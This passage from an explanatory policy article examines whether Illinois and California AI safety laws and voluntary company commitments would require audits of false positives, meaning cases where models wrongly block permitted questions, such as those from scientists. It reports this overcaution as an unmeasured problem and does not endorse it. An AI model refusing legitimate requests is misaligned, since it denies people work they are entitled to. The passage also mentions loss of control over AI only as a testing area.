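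But the bill is about preventing catastrophes, which it defines as incidents involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must describe how they reduce such risks and how they use third parties to assess whether those measures work. They must also publish general restrictions on how people may use a model. So a developer might have to disclose that it restricts virology, but not how often it also blocks permitted questions.

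A developer could voluntarily bring false positives into the Illinois audit. The bill requires developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, and the auditor checks whether they have. If a developer committed in its framework to measuring false-positive rates by profession, the auditor would have to check whether it had done so.

California's SB 813 creates a system for designating independent verification organizations, which assess the risks of AI systems. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any developer to hire one. Each organization must report annually on its methods and on changes to its governance or funding, but not on error rates. Applicants for designation must list the metrics they propose to use, so an applicant could propose false-positive rates by profession. The state must also convene working groups on standards, which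 could recommend such a metric.

Under AB 1405, anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with California law must register with the state from 2029. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor's report must cover the results, any deficiencies and the limits of the audit, including gaps in the auditor's access. An audit of wrongful blocks would probably fall outside this law unless another California law required developers to control them.

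Companies have also made voluntary commitments. In September 2026, the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to having third-party evaluators embedded in the company and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match it. A pledge to admit evaluators doesn't by itself oblige anyone to count false positives. Earlier that year, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make those dangers worse. All four concern what a model might do if safeguards fail. Evaluators testing for these dangers would have reason to look for missed attacks, but they would need a separate agreement with the company to find out which scientists it blocks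 by mistake.
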